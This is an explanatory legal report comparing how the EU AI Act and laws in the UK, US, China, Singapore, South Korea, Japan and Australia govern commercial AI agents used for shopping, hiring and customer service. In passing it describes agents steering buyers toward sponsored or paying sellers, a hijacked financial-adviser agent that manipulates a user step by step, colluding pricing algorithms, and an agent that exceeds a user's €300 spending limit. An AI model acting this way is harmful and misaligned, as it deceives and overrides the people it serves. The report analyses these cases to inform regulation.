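Other financial uses are more clearly outside the list, such as explaining a credit application, handling complaints about a refused loan or making personalised marketing offers, provided the agent plays no part in assessing the customer's creditworthiness. The list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not for car and home insurance.

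The high-risk list also covers an employer's agent that ranks candidates, but not a candidate's own agent that ranks vacancies or improves a CV. It would probably not cover the chatbots that advised women to ask for lower salaries than men, because they advised the candidate and had no role in the employer's decision.

### When a disclaimer is not enough

A general-purpose assistant that also shops is harder to classify, because the same product can screen CVs, which is a high-risk use. Gardhouse and colleagues write that, before the draft appeared, it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status by describing its product's intended use narrowly.

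Under the draft, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost anything must clearly and consistently exclude high-risk uses. Otherwise those uses count as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable, which makes the system high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the provider's other material promotes the prohibited uses. For example, a company could not rely on terms that prohibit ranking job applicants if its demonstration video showed a manager using the assistant to rank them.

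This could bring many well-known assistants into the high-risk class, or lead their providers to forbid high-risk uses more convincingly. Neither outcome would help shoppers much. In its discussion of credit scoring, the draft limits the compliance check to the system's high-risk purpose, even if the system has others. If regulators took the same approach to assistants, a provider would have to show that its assistant ranked applicants properly, but not televisions.

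The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive interpretation of the Act. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

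### What the hiring agent's provider and deployer must do

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. Article 9 requires it to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights for as long as the system is in use. This covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by supplying technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is enough for harms that arise when an agent interacts with other systems. They cite research on German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. A provider that tested one such algorithm alone might have found nothing wrong.

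Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, the provider may process sensitive information for this purpose, such as applicants' ethnicity. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this procedure suits a system that the provider tests and corrects once. They argue that an agent that adapts to new tasks would need repeated checks, but the Act requires the provider to delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

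Under Article 14, people must be able to understand the system's output, override it and stop it safely. This is difficult with an agent that works faster than anyone can follow. An automatic shutdown works only if the designers have foreseen what should trigger it. Some actions also can't be undone. If a hiring agent sends 500 rejections overnight, the recruiter who arrives in the morning is too late to stop them. Requiring a person to approve each rejection would prevent this, but would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

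The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the agent, monitor how it works and keep its logs. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system and, if a decision significantly affects them, explain the system's role on request. It usually does not have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before using it, because that duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance.

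Gardhouse and colleagues consider this division a serious weakness because the deployer chooses the agent's tools and permissions. They argue that the provider must specify oversight measures but that nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement them. A court might disagree, since the deployer must follow the instructions for use, and a provider could include the measures in those instructions.

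### Accuracy without a right answer

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues object that accuracy presupposes a right answer. An agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, may not have one, because it has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Measuring consistency doesn't solve the problem, since in practice it means checking whether accuracy scores stay stable over time.

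The hiring agent shows how much these measures can miss. Imagine that 40 equally qualified people apply for a job, half of them women, and the agent invites five men to interview. All five are suitable, so a test that asks whether the agent chose qualified candidates would give it full marks. If it did the same for every vacancy, it would also be perfectly consistent. Yet an agent that picked five of the 40 at random would choose only men with a probability of

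$$\frac{\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}} \approx 0.024$$

or about 2.4%. If this happened for three similar vacancies in a row, chance would be a very poor explanation. A tester can therefore detect the bias without knowing who the best candidate was, by comparing many choices. The criticism of accuracy is right, but it doesn't follow that nobody can test agents whose tasks have several good answers. Some parts of those tasks also have right answers, such as whether an applicant has a required licence or a television costs less than the buyer's limit.

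The same statistical approach could reveal that a shopping agent favours whichever seller pays it most. But the Act would not clearly require such a test even if shopping agents were high-risk, because Articles 9 and 10 are about health, safety, fundamental rights and discrimination. A regulator could argue that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions consumer protection, but that would be a weak basis for a duty to test for hidden commissions. Classifying shopping agents as high-risk would therefore not be enough to stop steering.

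Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness suits agents better than accuracy does, because it concerns how a system behaves when conditions change. But they say the Act defines it too narrowly, mostly in terms of technical faults, backups and fail-safes. An agent with no technical fault can still pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted.

For most high-risk systems, the provider checks its own compliance, and authorities do not approve the system before it goes on sale. Technical standards, which European standards bodies expected to complete in late 2026, help providers with this check. The standards describe how to measure accuracy but set no minimum score, so the provider of the hiring agent has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate.

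### Responsibility spread over many companies

An employer could also build its own hiring agent by telling a general office assistant to rank applicants. Under Article 25, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the system's provider and takes on the provider's duties. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

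Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider must cooperate with a company that becomes the new provider by changing a system's purpose in this way. The original provider must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use.

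This exception and the draft guidelines each give the original provider a reason to exclude high-risk uses. A clear and consistent exclusion keeps its assistant out of the high-risk class and frees the provider from having to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer then has all the duties of a provider without access to the information it needs to meet them. It is reasonable not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but the result could be harsh for a small employer that did not realise it had become a provider by instructing the assistant to rank applicants.

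Information can get lost between companies even when they all follow the rules. The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that a provider could report strong general performance with a few vague caveats, and that the companies building on the model have few ways to demand more.

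The makers of the tools an agent uses are often outside these categories. If the hiring agent relies on a separate service to search professional profiles, that service may be neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act mostly leaves the hiring agent's provider to get information from the service by contract. When several companies' agents interact, no single company can see the whole interaction. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could start by pooling the information companies already have to report.

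### The case for the Act's approach

The Commission says the short list of high-risk uses keeps the duties targeted and spares most AI systems unnecessary burdens. High-risk status doesn't ban a system, and the same classification applies in every EU country. Keeping the list short is reasonable for many commercial agents. A shop that rents a refund agent already has to obey consumer law, and a customer who gets a wrong answer can often check it against the shop's written terms. A formal risk management system would cost the shop a lot and might add little.

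Duties that apply before release are most useful when the people affected cannot tell that something went wrong. A rejected applicant rarely learns how an agent ranked the others, so it makes sense to require the provider to look for bias before anyone applies. The same reasoning counts against exempting shopping agents from these duties, because a buyer cannot see the cheaper television that the agent passed over. An exemption is easier to justify for wrong refund answers, which customers are more likely to notice, than for hidden steering.

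The Act also puts duties directly on the software vendor, as provider, whether or not an applicant sues. It thus settles in advance how far a vendor can be responsible for its customers' hiring, which American courts are still working out in Mobley's case.

Gardhouse and colleagues accept that parts of the Act suit agents fairly well, and write that the continuous process in Article 9 could catch failures that Article 15 misses. Some of their criticism applies only to agents that keep learning after release. Many commercial agents run on a fixed model with fixed tools until the provider updates them, so testing them before release is still informative. The test has to be repeated for each release because an update can change an agent's behaviour, as when one reversed Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for products in the bottom row.

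Another criticism is that companies cannot tell which class their systems fall into. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a March 2023 study of 106 uses of AI, in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%. Lawmakers had not yet agreed the final text at that point, and the Commission's draft now contains many worked examples, so a repeat of the study would probably find fewer unclear cases. The examples of the plumber and the television bought on instalments suggest that some would remain.

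The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones without a full legislative process, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Ordinary shopping is in none of those areas, so making shopping agents high-risk would almost certainly require Parliament and the member states to amend the Act.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

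Outside the high-risk class, the most practical duty for commercial agents is in Article 50. The provider of a system that interacts directly with people must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The duty also protects people other than the agent's user. For example, if a consumer's agent phones a small shop to ask about stock, the shopkeeper should be told that the caller is a machine.

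The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The "Digital Omnibus" on AI* (2026), the core transparency duties also cover in-scope systems already on the market.

Such a notice does little to help a customer judge whether to trust the answer. It does not have to mention hallucinations or disclose that a seller pays for recommendations, though consumer law deals with the latter. Even a clear warning about sponsorship did little to help the e-book readers, so a notice with only the words "you are chatting with an AI" is unlikely to do better.

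### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 bans a few practices, whatever the system's risk class. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

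Most of the steering that researchers have measured would probably not count as harmful manipulation under the Act. The assistants that persuaded e-book readers to choose sponsored books clearly changed decisions, and the version that hid its intent was arguably deceptive, but a reader who chooses a slightly different book has not suffered significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are also not harmful manipulation in themselves.

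The payday loan tests come closer to what the Act prohibits, because the user's financial distress is an economic vulnerability and such a loan can cause serious harm. A regulator would still have to show that the system exploited the user's situation and distorted their behaviour, and a brief mention of a lender might not be enough.

Small losses spread over many buyers are harder to assess. Overpaying by $40 for a television is not significant harm to one household, but the ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try to add up a million such losses. No authority seems to have tested that argument against a shopping agent. A claim under consumer law would be easier to prove because it does not require significant harm.

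### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Most commercial agents run on a general-purpose model, and the Act has separate rules for the companies that make those models. The most advanced models count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta has refused to sign.

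The code's safety chapter covers agents more thoroughly than the rules on high-risk systems do. Providers have to test a model with the tools and software it is likely to work with, use independent evaluators, and hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues call this framework comparatively comprehensive. They suggest that a provider might have to let an agent manage customer requests over a long period to see whether it starts taking unintended actions as conditions change.

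However, the code says little that would make such an agent truthful or impartial. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This could cover an agent that persuades millions of people to buy a dangerous investment, but it would not normally cover a refund agent that gets a deadline wrong or an assistant that names the same phone brand in nearly every answer.

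Providers must also look for other systemic risks, so the list of four does not rule out misinformation or discrimination. But the Act defines a systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Ordinary falsehoods fit this definition poorly because they come from a model's weaknesses, and older models usually produce more of them. If enough agents shared a model that preferred one brand, that preference could affect the whole EU market, but a much simpler model could have the same preference. For similar reasons, Gardhouse and colleagues find it uncertain whether discriminatory outputs count as a systemic risk.

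Signatories also choose their own safeguards, provided they can justify them as appropriate. Many of these safeguards block individual harmful requests or answers. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a financial adviser agent, hijacked by an outsider, that gradually steers the user through what it emphasises and when. A filter that checks each reply separately would not stop this, because each reply is sensible on its own.

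### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the original start date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Rule | Television shopping agent | Hiring agent | Applies from |
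|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Yes | Yes | February 2025 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Through the model it runs on | Through the model it runs on | August 2025 |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes, if it communicates with applicants | August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses in Annex III | No | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
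| High-risk duties for regulated products | No | No | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans, which have little to do with shopping or hiring, start on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

If a biased agent rejects an applicant today, the applicant can rely on discrimination and data protection law, but not on the AI Act's high-risk duties, which begin in December 2027. Some agents may be exempt even after that, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Companies update agents often, so the exemption may not last long, although a provider could argue that switching to a newer model is not a significant change.

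The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, restrict a model's sale and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

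National authorities normally supervise the systems that companies build on these models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the AI Office's role in supervising them. The AI Office now supervises a system when the same company makes both the system and its model. For example, the AI Office is generally responsible for a shopping agent that OpenAI sells and runs on its own model, while a national authority is responsible for an identical agent that a software firm builds on OpenAI's model.

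## How do other jurisdictions' approaches compare with the EU's?

Outside the EU, a company is usually responsible for what its own agent tells customers, much as it is within the EU. The rules cover less when the agent belongs to the consumer. China has a national policy written for agents, and Singapore has a voluntary framework. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Australia mostly apply older laws, while South Korea has an AI statute that classifies systems by their use, as the EU's does.

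Jurisdictions differ in whether they have written rules for agents, who is responsible for a business's agent, whether a company must disclose commercial influence on its recommendations, which kinds of discrimination the law covers, and what the regulator can do.

### United Kingdom

The UK has no AI statute and no binding rules specific to agents. General consumer law applies instead, and the CMA published guidance on 9 March 2026 explaining how. The guidance starts from the principle that a business is as responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, regardless of who built the agent.

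The practical advice is that, before launch, the shop should test the agent against customers' statutory rights and its own terms, which may be more generous. After launch, someone with suitable experience should regularly read what the agent tells people. In the CMA's refund example, the agent sometimes ignores the shop's extended returns policy, and the shop has to notice this and correct the agent's prompts quickly. The CMA also warns that an agent can mislead customers by leaving out information.

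The guidance is looser than EU law on disclosure. A British business has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, whereas the AI Act requires a notice unless it is obvious that they are.

The CMA's guidance is stricter than the EU's rules on hidden commissions. One of its examples is a deal-comparison service whose agent asks customers what they want and finds the cheapest matching deals. The guidance says the business should disclose how much of the market the agent looked at, what data it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. Suppose the agent checks six of 40 broadband companies, and four of the six pay a flat commission. "The cheapest deal I found" would be true, but most customers would take it to mean "the cheapest deal". The EU's blacklist covers payments for a higher ranking but not flat commissions, while the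 CMA's phrase "any links with suppliers" covers both. However, the guidance does not bind courts, so in a disputed case the CMA would have to show that the omission broke the underlying statute.

The guidance's closest example to a consumer's agent is the comparison service. The guidance covers how a business should treat its customers, but not who pays when an agent acting for a consumer accepts the wrong deal from a third company. The CMA's research paper, *Agentic AI and consumers*, goes a little further. It gives the example of an agent that manages a household's contracts, and lists hidden incentives and mistaken switches among the risks. Its safeguards include "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions", but only as an illustration of good practice, so someone in the position of the €420 ticket buyer could not rely on it to sue.

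Companies seem unsure how existing rules apply when an agent acts for a consumer. When the DRCF asked for views on agents in autumn 2025, respondents wanted regulators to clarify this.

The DRCF's joint paper is more useful on how the four regulators' responsibilities overlap. For the retailer's assistant in its example, it sets out when each one might act:

- The data protection regulator would step in if the assistant decided on its own whether to offer someone credit.
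- The financial regulator would expect good outcomes for customers if it recommended insurance.
- The communications regulator might treat it as a search service, with duties concerning illegal content, if it gathered offers from other shops' websites.
- The CMA would be interested if it steered customers away from rivals' offers.

The paper is foresight work and does not set policy. It also states that its assistant serves a single retailer and does not provide general comparison across shops, so it too mostly leaves out independent shopping agents.

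British discrimination law covers ordinary purchases more fully than the EU directives do. The Equality Act 2010 protects customers of shops and services from discrimination on grounds including disability, religion, sexual orientation and, for adults, age, as well as ethnicity and sex. An older customer whose agent never shows her the best televisions could have a claim in Britain but not under the EU directives. She would have to bring it herself or persuade the equality regulator to take it up, because the CMA does not enforce that Act.

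Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able, without going to court first, to decide that a company broke consumer law, fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. It can also give a company "strategic market status" and then write rules for it, including rules against self-preferencing. The EU's Digital Markets Act applies a fixed list of bans to every gatekeeper, so the British system is slower to start but easier to adapt to a new product. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included AI Overviews and AI Mode but left out the Gemini assistant.

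The CMA does not seem to have fined anyone over an AI agent yet. It cites its action against websites that used false urgency claims as evidence that it can tackle a sales system's design as well as its wording. It also says that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" would be wrong for the UK.

### United States

In the United States, federal agencies and the 50 states share the regulation of AI, and the federal government is now trying to stop some states from regulating it. No general federal statute covers AI. The FTC acts against deception, so far mainly in companies' claims about their AI, and other agencies enforce older laws on jobs, credit and housing. Agencies can withdraw guidance quickly, but doing so leaves the underlying statute in force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) reports that the consumer finance regulator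 withdrew its guidance on explaining AI credit refusals in May 2025, but that the law still entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons.

Every US state has a general statute against deceptive trade practices, and most let consumers sue under it, which they cannot do under the FTC Act. Many states have also passed laws specific to AI, including Colorado's law on automated decisions and California's ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously. Utah's 2024 act is closest to the CMA's position, since it stops a company accused of breaking the state's consumer laws from arguing in its defence that generative AI made the statement. Texas bans certain uses of AI, including intentional discrimination, but under its law unequal results alone do not prove intent. California's law on frontier models deals with catastrophic risks and would not help a customer who was refused a refund.

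None of these laws sets out what a shopping agent may do for its user. The AI AGENT Act is still a proposal, and the old rule on "electronic agents" allows software to form a contract but doesn't specify who is liable for its mistakes.

An attempt to override state AI laws first failed in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down if it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The order therefore created a Justice Department task force to sue states, and it told agencies to attach conditions to some federal funds, including broadband grants. It also told the FTC to explain when state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI output conflict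 with the federal ban on deception.

The order criticised Colorado's AI Act by name, and Colorado replaced the act five months later. Federal pressure may have contributed, but the state already had doubts about the act and might well have replaced it anyway.

Darapaneni and colleagues report that, as of October 2026, the order was in force but contested and Congress had still not overridden state laws. A company that sells an agent nationwide therefore still has to follow each state's law.

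If Congress overrode state laws written specifically for AI, a customer given a false answer about prices or refunds could probably still sue for misrepresentation, because that law applies to anyone who misleads a customer. Utah's rule and Colorado's notice requirements would be more likely to be overridden. The effect would depend on the wording, and a broad override could also block general laws from being applied to AI systems.

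The FTC also has weaker enforcement powers than the CMA. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to get money back for consumers. State attorneys general can often seek penalties straight away, which is another reason the dispute over state power matters.

### China

China regulated much of what AI agents do before it wrote any rules specifically about them. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require a company to tell users that an algorithm is choosing for them, publish the algorithm's basic principles and let users switch off personalised recommendations. They also forbid unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a consumer's habits. By contrast, EU law generally requires a trader only to disclose that it has personalised a price.

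China's generative AI rules of August 2023 apply to services offered to the public. Providers must take effective measures to make output more accurate and reliable, and to prevent discrimination in the design and training of a model. The EU has no comparable accuracy duty for a general chatbot. The developer's win in the Hangzhou case suggests that, in practice, the Chinese duty requires providers to make an effort rather than guarantee accuracy.

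Since September 2025, companies in China have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) reports that enforcement has intensified, and *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists the video app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng among those sanctioned. These labels don't show whether an answer is true or whether a seller paid for it. Advertising rules address payment by requiring companies to mark two things as advertising: paid search rankings, and product reviews that promote goods and carry a shopping link. Many shopping assistants produce content that fits the second description.

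On 8 May 2026, three Chinese agencies issued a policy document on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as a way to regulate the technology and speed up its adoption. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, developers should separate the decisions that only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user keeps the final say throughout, and the agent must not go beyond what the user authorised.

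No other government discussed here has stated the problem of the €420 ticket so directly. An agent told to spend at most €300 would plainly be exceeding its authorisation by buying it. But the document sets no fines or start date, and gives the buyer no right to recover the extra €120. It mostly describes what officials and companies should develop next.

It also divides agents by risk, in a way that closely resembles the AI Act. Agents in sensitive sectors face registration, testing and product recalls. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on companies to assess themselves and on platforms to police what they host. The document does not place shopping in either group, but it promotes agents for online shopping and round-the-clock customer service, so the lighter treatment seems likely. It lists "induced consumption" and false advertising as conduct that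 industry bodies should penalise through voluntary credit ratings.

What has followed is mostly voluntary or technical:

- In June, China adopted its first standard for connecting agents, which includes digital identities for them, as Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, reports. An identity could help a harmed customer find out which company was behind an agent.
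- Mills reports that a new version of the government's AI safety framework, published in September, extends to agents.
- In November, 20 organisations including Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent signed a self-discipline pact on agents. Consumer rights are one part of its eight commitments, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026).

A stricter set of Chinese rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, covers human-like companions that offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules exclude customer service bots, as China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) explains. They are easy to mistake for a law on commercial agents because two large apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their "agent" features in response.

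China's Supreme People's Court issued 24 provisions on 7 September 2026 to guide courts in AI disputes. They create no new law but carry considerable authority, Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. An AI system bears no responsibility itself. Unless a statute says otherwise, a claimant who sues in tort must prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what the defendant did to prevent harm, and whether the defendant could have foreseen and controlled the risk. The court chose this approach to avoid discouraging a young industry. Claimants must therefore prove what happened inside a system that the defendant controls, a difficulty that the EU's withdrawn liability directive was meant to ease.

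The court was firmer about unequal treatment. Businesses are liable if their algorithms treat consumers unreasonably differently and cause harm, according to Lv (2026), in *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* describes this as a rule about charging people different prices for the same thing. If judges read it that narrowly, it would not cover an agent that shows rich travellers only the expensive flight, though the wider wording Lv reports could.

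The guidance also lets providers of generative AI avoid paying compensation if they promptly remove infringing content after a complaint. The Munich court refused Google similar protection for its AI Overviews. The Chinese rule suits false claims about a person, who can find them and complain, but not a wrong answer about a refund, which the customer has usually relied on before anyone knows it is wrong. Providers can still be held liable under Chinese law. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reported in June 2026 that the court ruled against a provider over false statements that damaged someone's reputation, though it did not impose strict liability.

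Chinese regulators can order changes to a service or suspend it, which probably worries companies more than the fines. Fines under the rules on recommendation algorithms are capped at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though the data protection law allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover.

### Singapore

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) contrasts this "bottom-up" framework with China's top-down approach, which starts from sectors the state wants to develop.

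Singapore's framework sets out what a company should do as it builds and runs an agent. First, the company should limit the risk in advance by choosing suitable tasks and restricting the agent's tools, data and freedom to act. Second, it should make particular people accountable and decide which steps need human approval. Third, it should use technical controls, such as testing the agent before release and monitoring it afterwards. Finally, it should tell users what the agent can do and train the staff who work with it.

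Each of these steps could have stopped the €420 booking. The developer could have given the agent a virtual card with a €300 limit, or required the user's approval for any non-refundable ticket. Tests could have shown how often the agent broke a price limit, and a clear notice might have persuaded the user to check. As engineering advice, these steps are more useful than anything in the AI Act on shopping agents.

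Companies follow Singapore's framework for AI agents voluntarily and face no penalty for ignoring it. It could still have some legal effect, because a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The framework states that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, but customers have to rely on ordinary law for redress. Singapore's fair trading act lets consumers sue over misleading claims, and its general ban on such claims also covers hidden commissions. The consumer regulator can ask a court to stop a persistent offender but cannot impose fines itself. Singapore has passed a law against discrimination at work, but no general law forbids private shops from discriminating among their customers.

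### South Korea, Japan and Australia

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, resembles a lighter version of the EU's AI Act. It imposes duties on "high-impact" AI in fields such as hiring, lending and health care, but not ordinary shopping. It also requires companies to tell users when a product runs on generative AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

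Korean companies that steer customers face more risk from the competition authority, which in 2024 fined the online retailer Coupang about 163 billion won (over $100 million) for pushing its own products up its search rankings and having employees review them. Coupang challenged the decision in court. The authority also requires disclosure of paid endorsements. The national human rights commission can investigate discrimination against customers on many grounds, but it can usually only recommend a remedy.

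Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines, but the government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise companies. A rule from October 2023, more relevant to steering, bans advertising that consumers cannot recognise as advertising. It binds the business whose goods are on sale, not the person or service that recommends them. If a camera maker pays an independent agent's developer for hidden recommendations, only the camera maker breaks the rule. Japan has no general ban on discrimination by shops, although businesses must not discriminate against disabled customers.

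Australia relies on its consumer law, which is enforced by the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), an independent body that also administers competition law (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining ACCC*). A business can breach the ban on misleading conduct without intending to mislead, and penalties can exceed 50 million Australian dollars. Federal law also protects customers from discrimination based on race, sex, age or disability. In November 2026 the ACCC issued advice on AI shopping agents, which creates no new legal duties.

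Australia has the best precedent on a biased recommendation. The hotel comparison site Trivago advertised that it would help people find the cheapest rates. Its algorithm gave great weight to how much each booking site paid per click, and in about two-thirds of listings it highlighted an offer that was not the cheapest. After experts for both sides had examined the algorithm and its data, a court found this misleading in 2020 and later ordered Trivago to pay 44.7 million Australian dollars.

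An agent that claims to find the best deal but ranks sellers higher if they pay more would be in much the same position as Trivago. However, the case depended on Trivago's promise about cheap rates, so a developer could reduce the legal risk by promising less.

### Scoring the regimes

Darapaneni and colleagues tried to measure how well regulation covers AI agents, using a hypothetical medical system that reads chest X-rays, drafts referrals and, in some clinics, books follow-up tests by itself. They divided the system into eight layers, from its source data to the feedback it learns from, and scored six regulatory regimes on each. A regime scores 0 if no provision covers the layer, 1 if only voluntary guidance or an indirect rule does, 2 if a general duty does, and 3 if a specific, enforceable duty targets it.

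The six regimes average 2.3 for source data and 2.3 for the model, but 0.3 for the agent layer, where the system chains its steps together and uses the authority someone has given it. Four of them, including the AI Act, score zero on that layer. A company could therefore obey every rule and still run what the book calls a compliant yet ungoverned system, such as an agent that books a test for a patient whose notes record that she declined one.

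The example is persuasive, but the number depends heavily on what the scorers counted. Two of the six "regimes" are voluntary standards, one from the American standards agency and one from the International Organization for Standardization. The other four are the AI Act, India's data protection law, China's AI rules, and American federal and state law. The book says China has no instrument for agents, which overlooks the policy of May 2026. Counting that policy as guidance would raise China's score to 1 and the average to 0.5. The table gives the United States a zero even though it cites the rule that lets electronic agents form contracts.

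General consumer law makes a much bigger difference, and the scoring leaves it out. All four jurisdictions with binding law in the table forbid businesses to mislead consumers, whether through an employee or through software. If that counted as "a duty of general scope", each would score 2, and the average for the agent layer would be

$$\frac{4 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{6} \approx 1.7$$

which is as high as the score for the system's output. That would be generous, since such laws do little for a hospital patient and say nothing about how one agent may pass a task to another. But for a shop's refund agent it is closer to the truth than 0.3.

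The averages also treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3, although the scale only ranks the rules. The scores don't measure whether anyone enforces those rules. The paper presents the scores as interpretations and gives a reason for each, so that readers can change them. Its evidence best supports a narrower claim, that AI-specific law has hardly begun to define how much authority a person can hand to software.

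### When the parties are in different countries

Suppose someone in London asks an agent made by an American company for a good rice cooker under £150. The agent finds a well-reviewed one at a small shop in Osaka and orders it. The shop's listing correctly says, in Japanese, that the cooker needs Japan's 100-volt supply, but British sockets deliver 230 volts.

The buyer is unlikely to succeed in a claim against the shop, which described its product accurately. Under British rules, the buyer would have 14 days after delivery to cancel an online purchase without giving a reason. But British and EU consumers are generally protected by their home country's rules only if the seller directs its business towards that country. Courts look at signs such as the language, currency and delivery options, and it is not enough that people in that country can open the website. This shop sells in Japanese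 and in yen, so Japanese law would probably apply, and it lets an online shop exclude returns if it says so clearly.

A person browsing from London would rarely end up in such a shop. But an agent reads Japanese as easily as English, so many more shoppers may lose the protection of their own law without noticing. A developer could prevent much of this by making the agent warn the user before it buys from a seller that does not serve the user's country.

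The buyer has a better claim against the agent's provider. Because the provider offers its service to people in Britain, it cannot use its choice of American law to remove their basic consumer rights, and they can sue at home. Australian courts reached a similar result when they fined the American game company Valve three million Australian dollars for telling customers that they had no right to refunds. They held that Australian consumer guarantees applied even though Valve's terms specified the law of Washington State. If the provider has no assets in Britain, however, a buyer who wins must ask an American court to enforce the judgment, which would not be worth doing for a rice cooker. American users often have a different problem, because a provider's terms may require individual arbitration and bar them from suing as a group.

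Paying by credit card can sometimes solve the distance problem. For purchases above £100 and up to £30,000, British law makes the card company jointly liable if the seller, even a foreign one, misrepresents the goods or breaks the contract. If the Osaka shop had wrongly advertised a 230-volt cooker, the buyer could claim the money from the card company in Britain, but the card company isn't liable here because the agent made the mistake.

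Flights are again an exception, because the EU rule that gives consumers the protection of their home country's law does not cover most transport contracts. The buyer of the €420 ticket therefore could not rely on it against a foreign airline.

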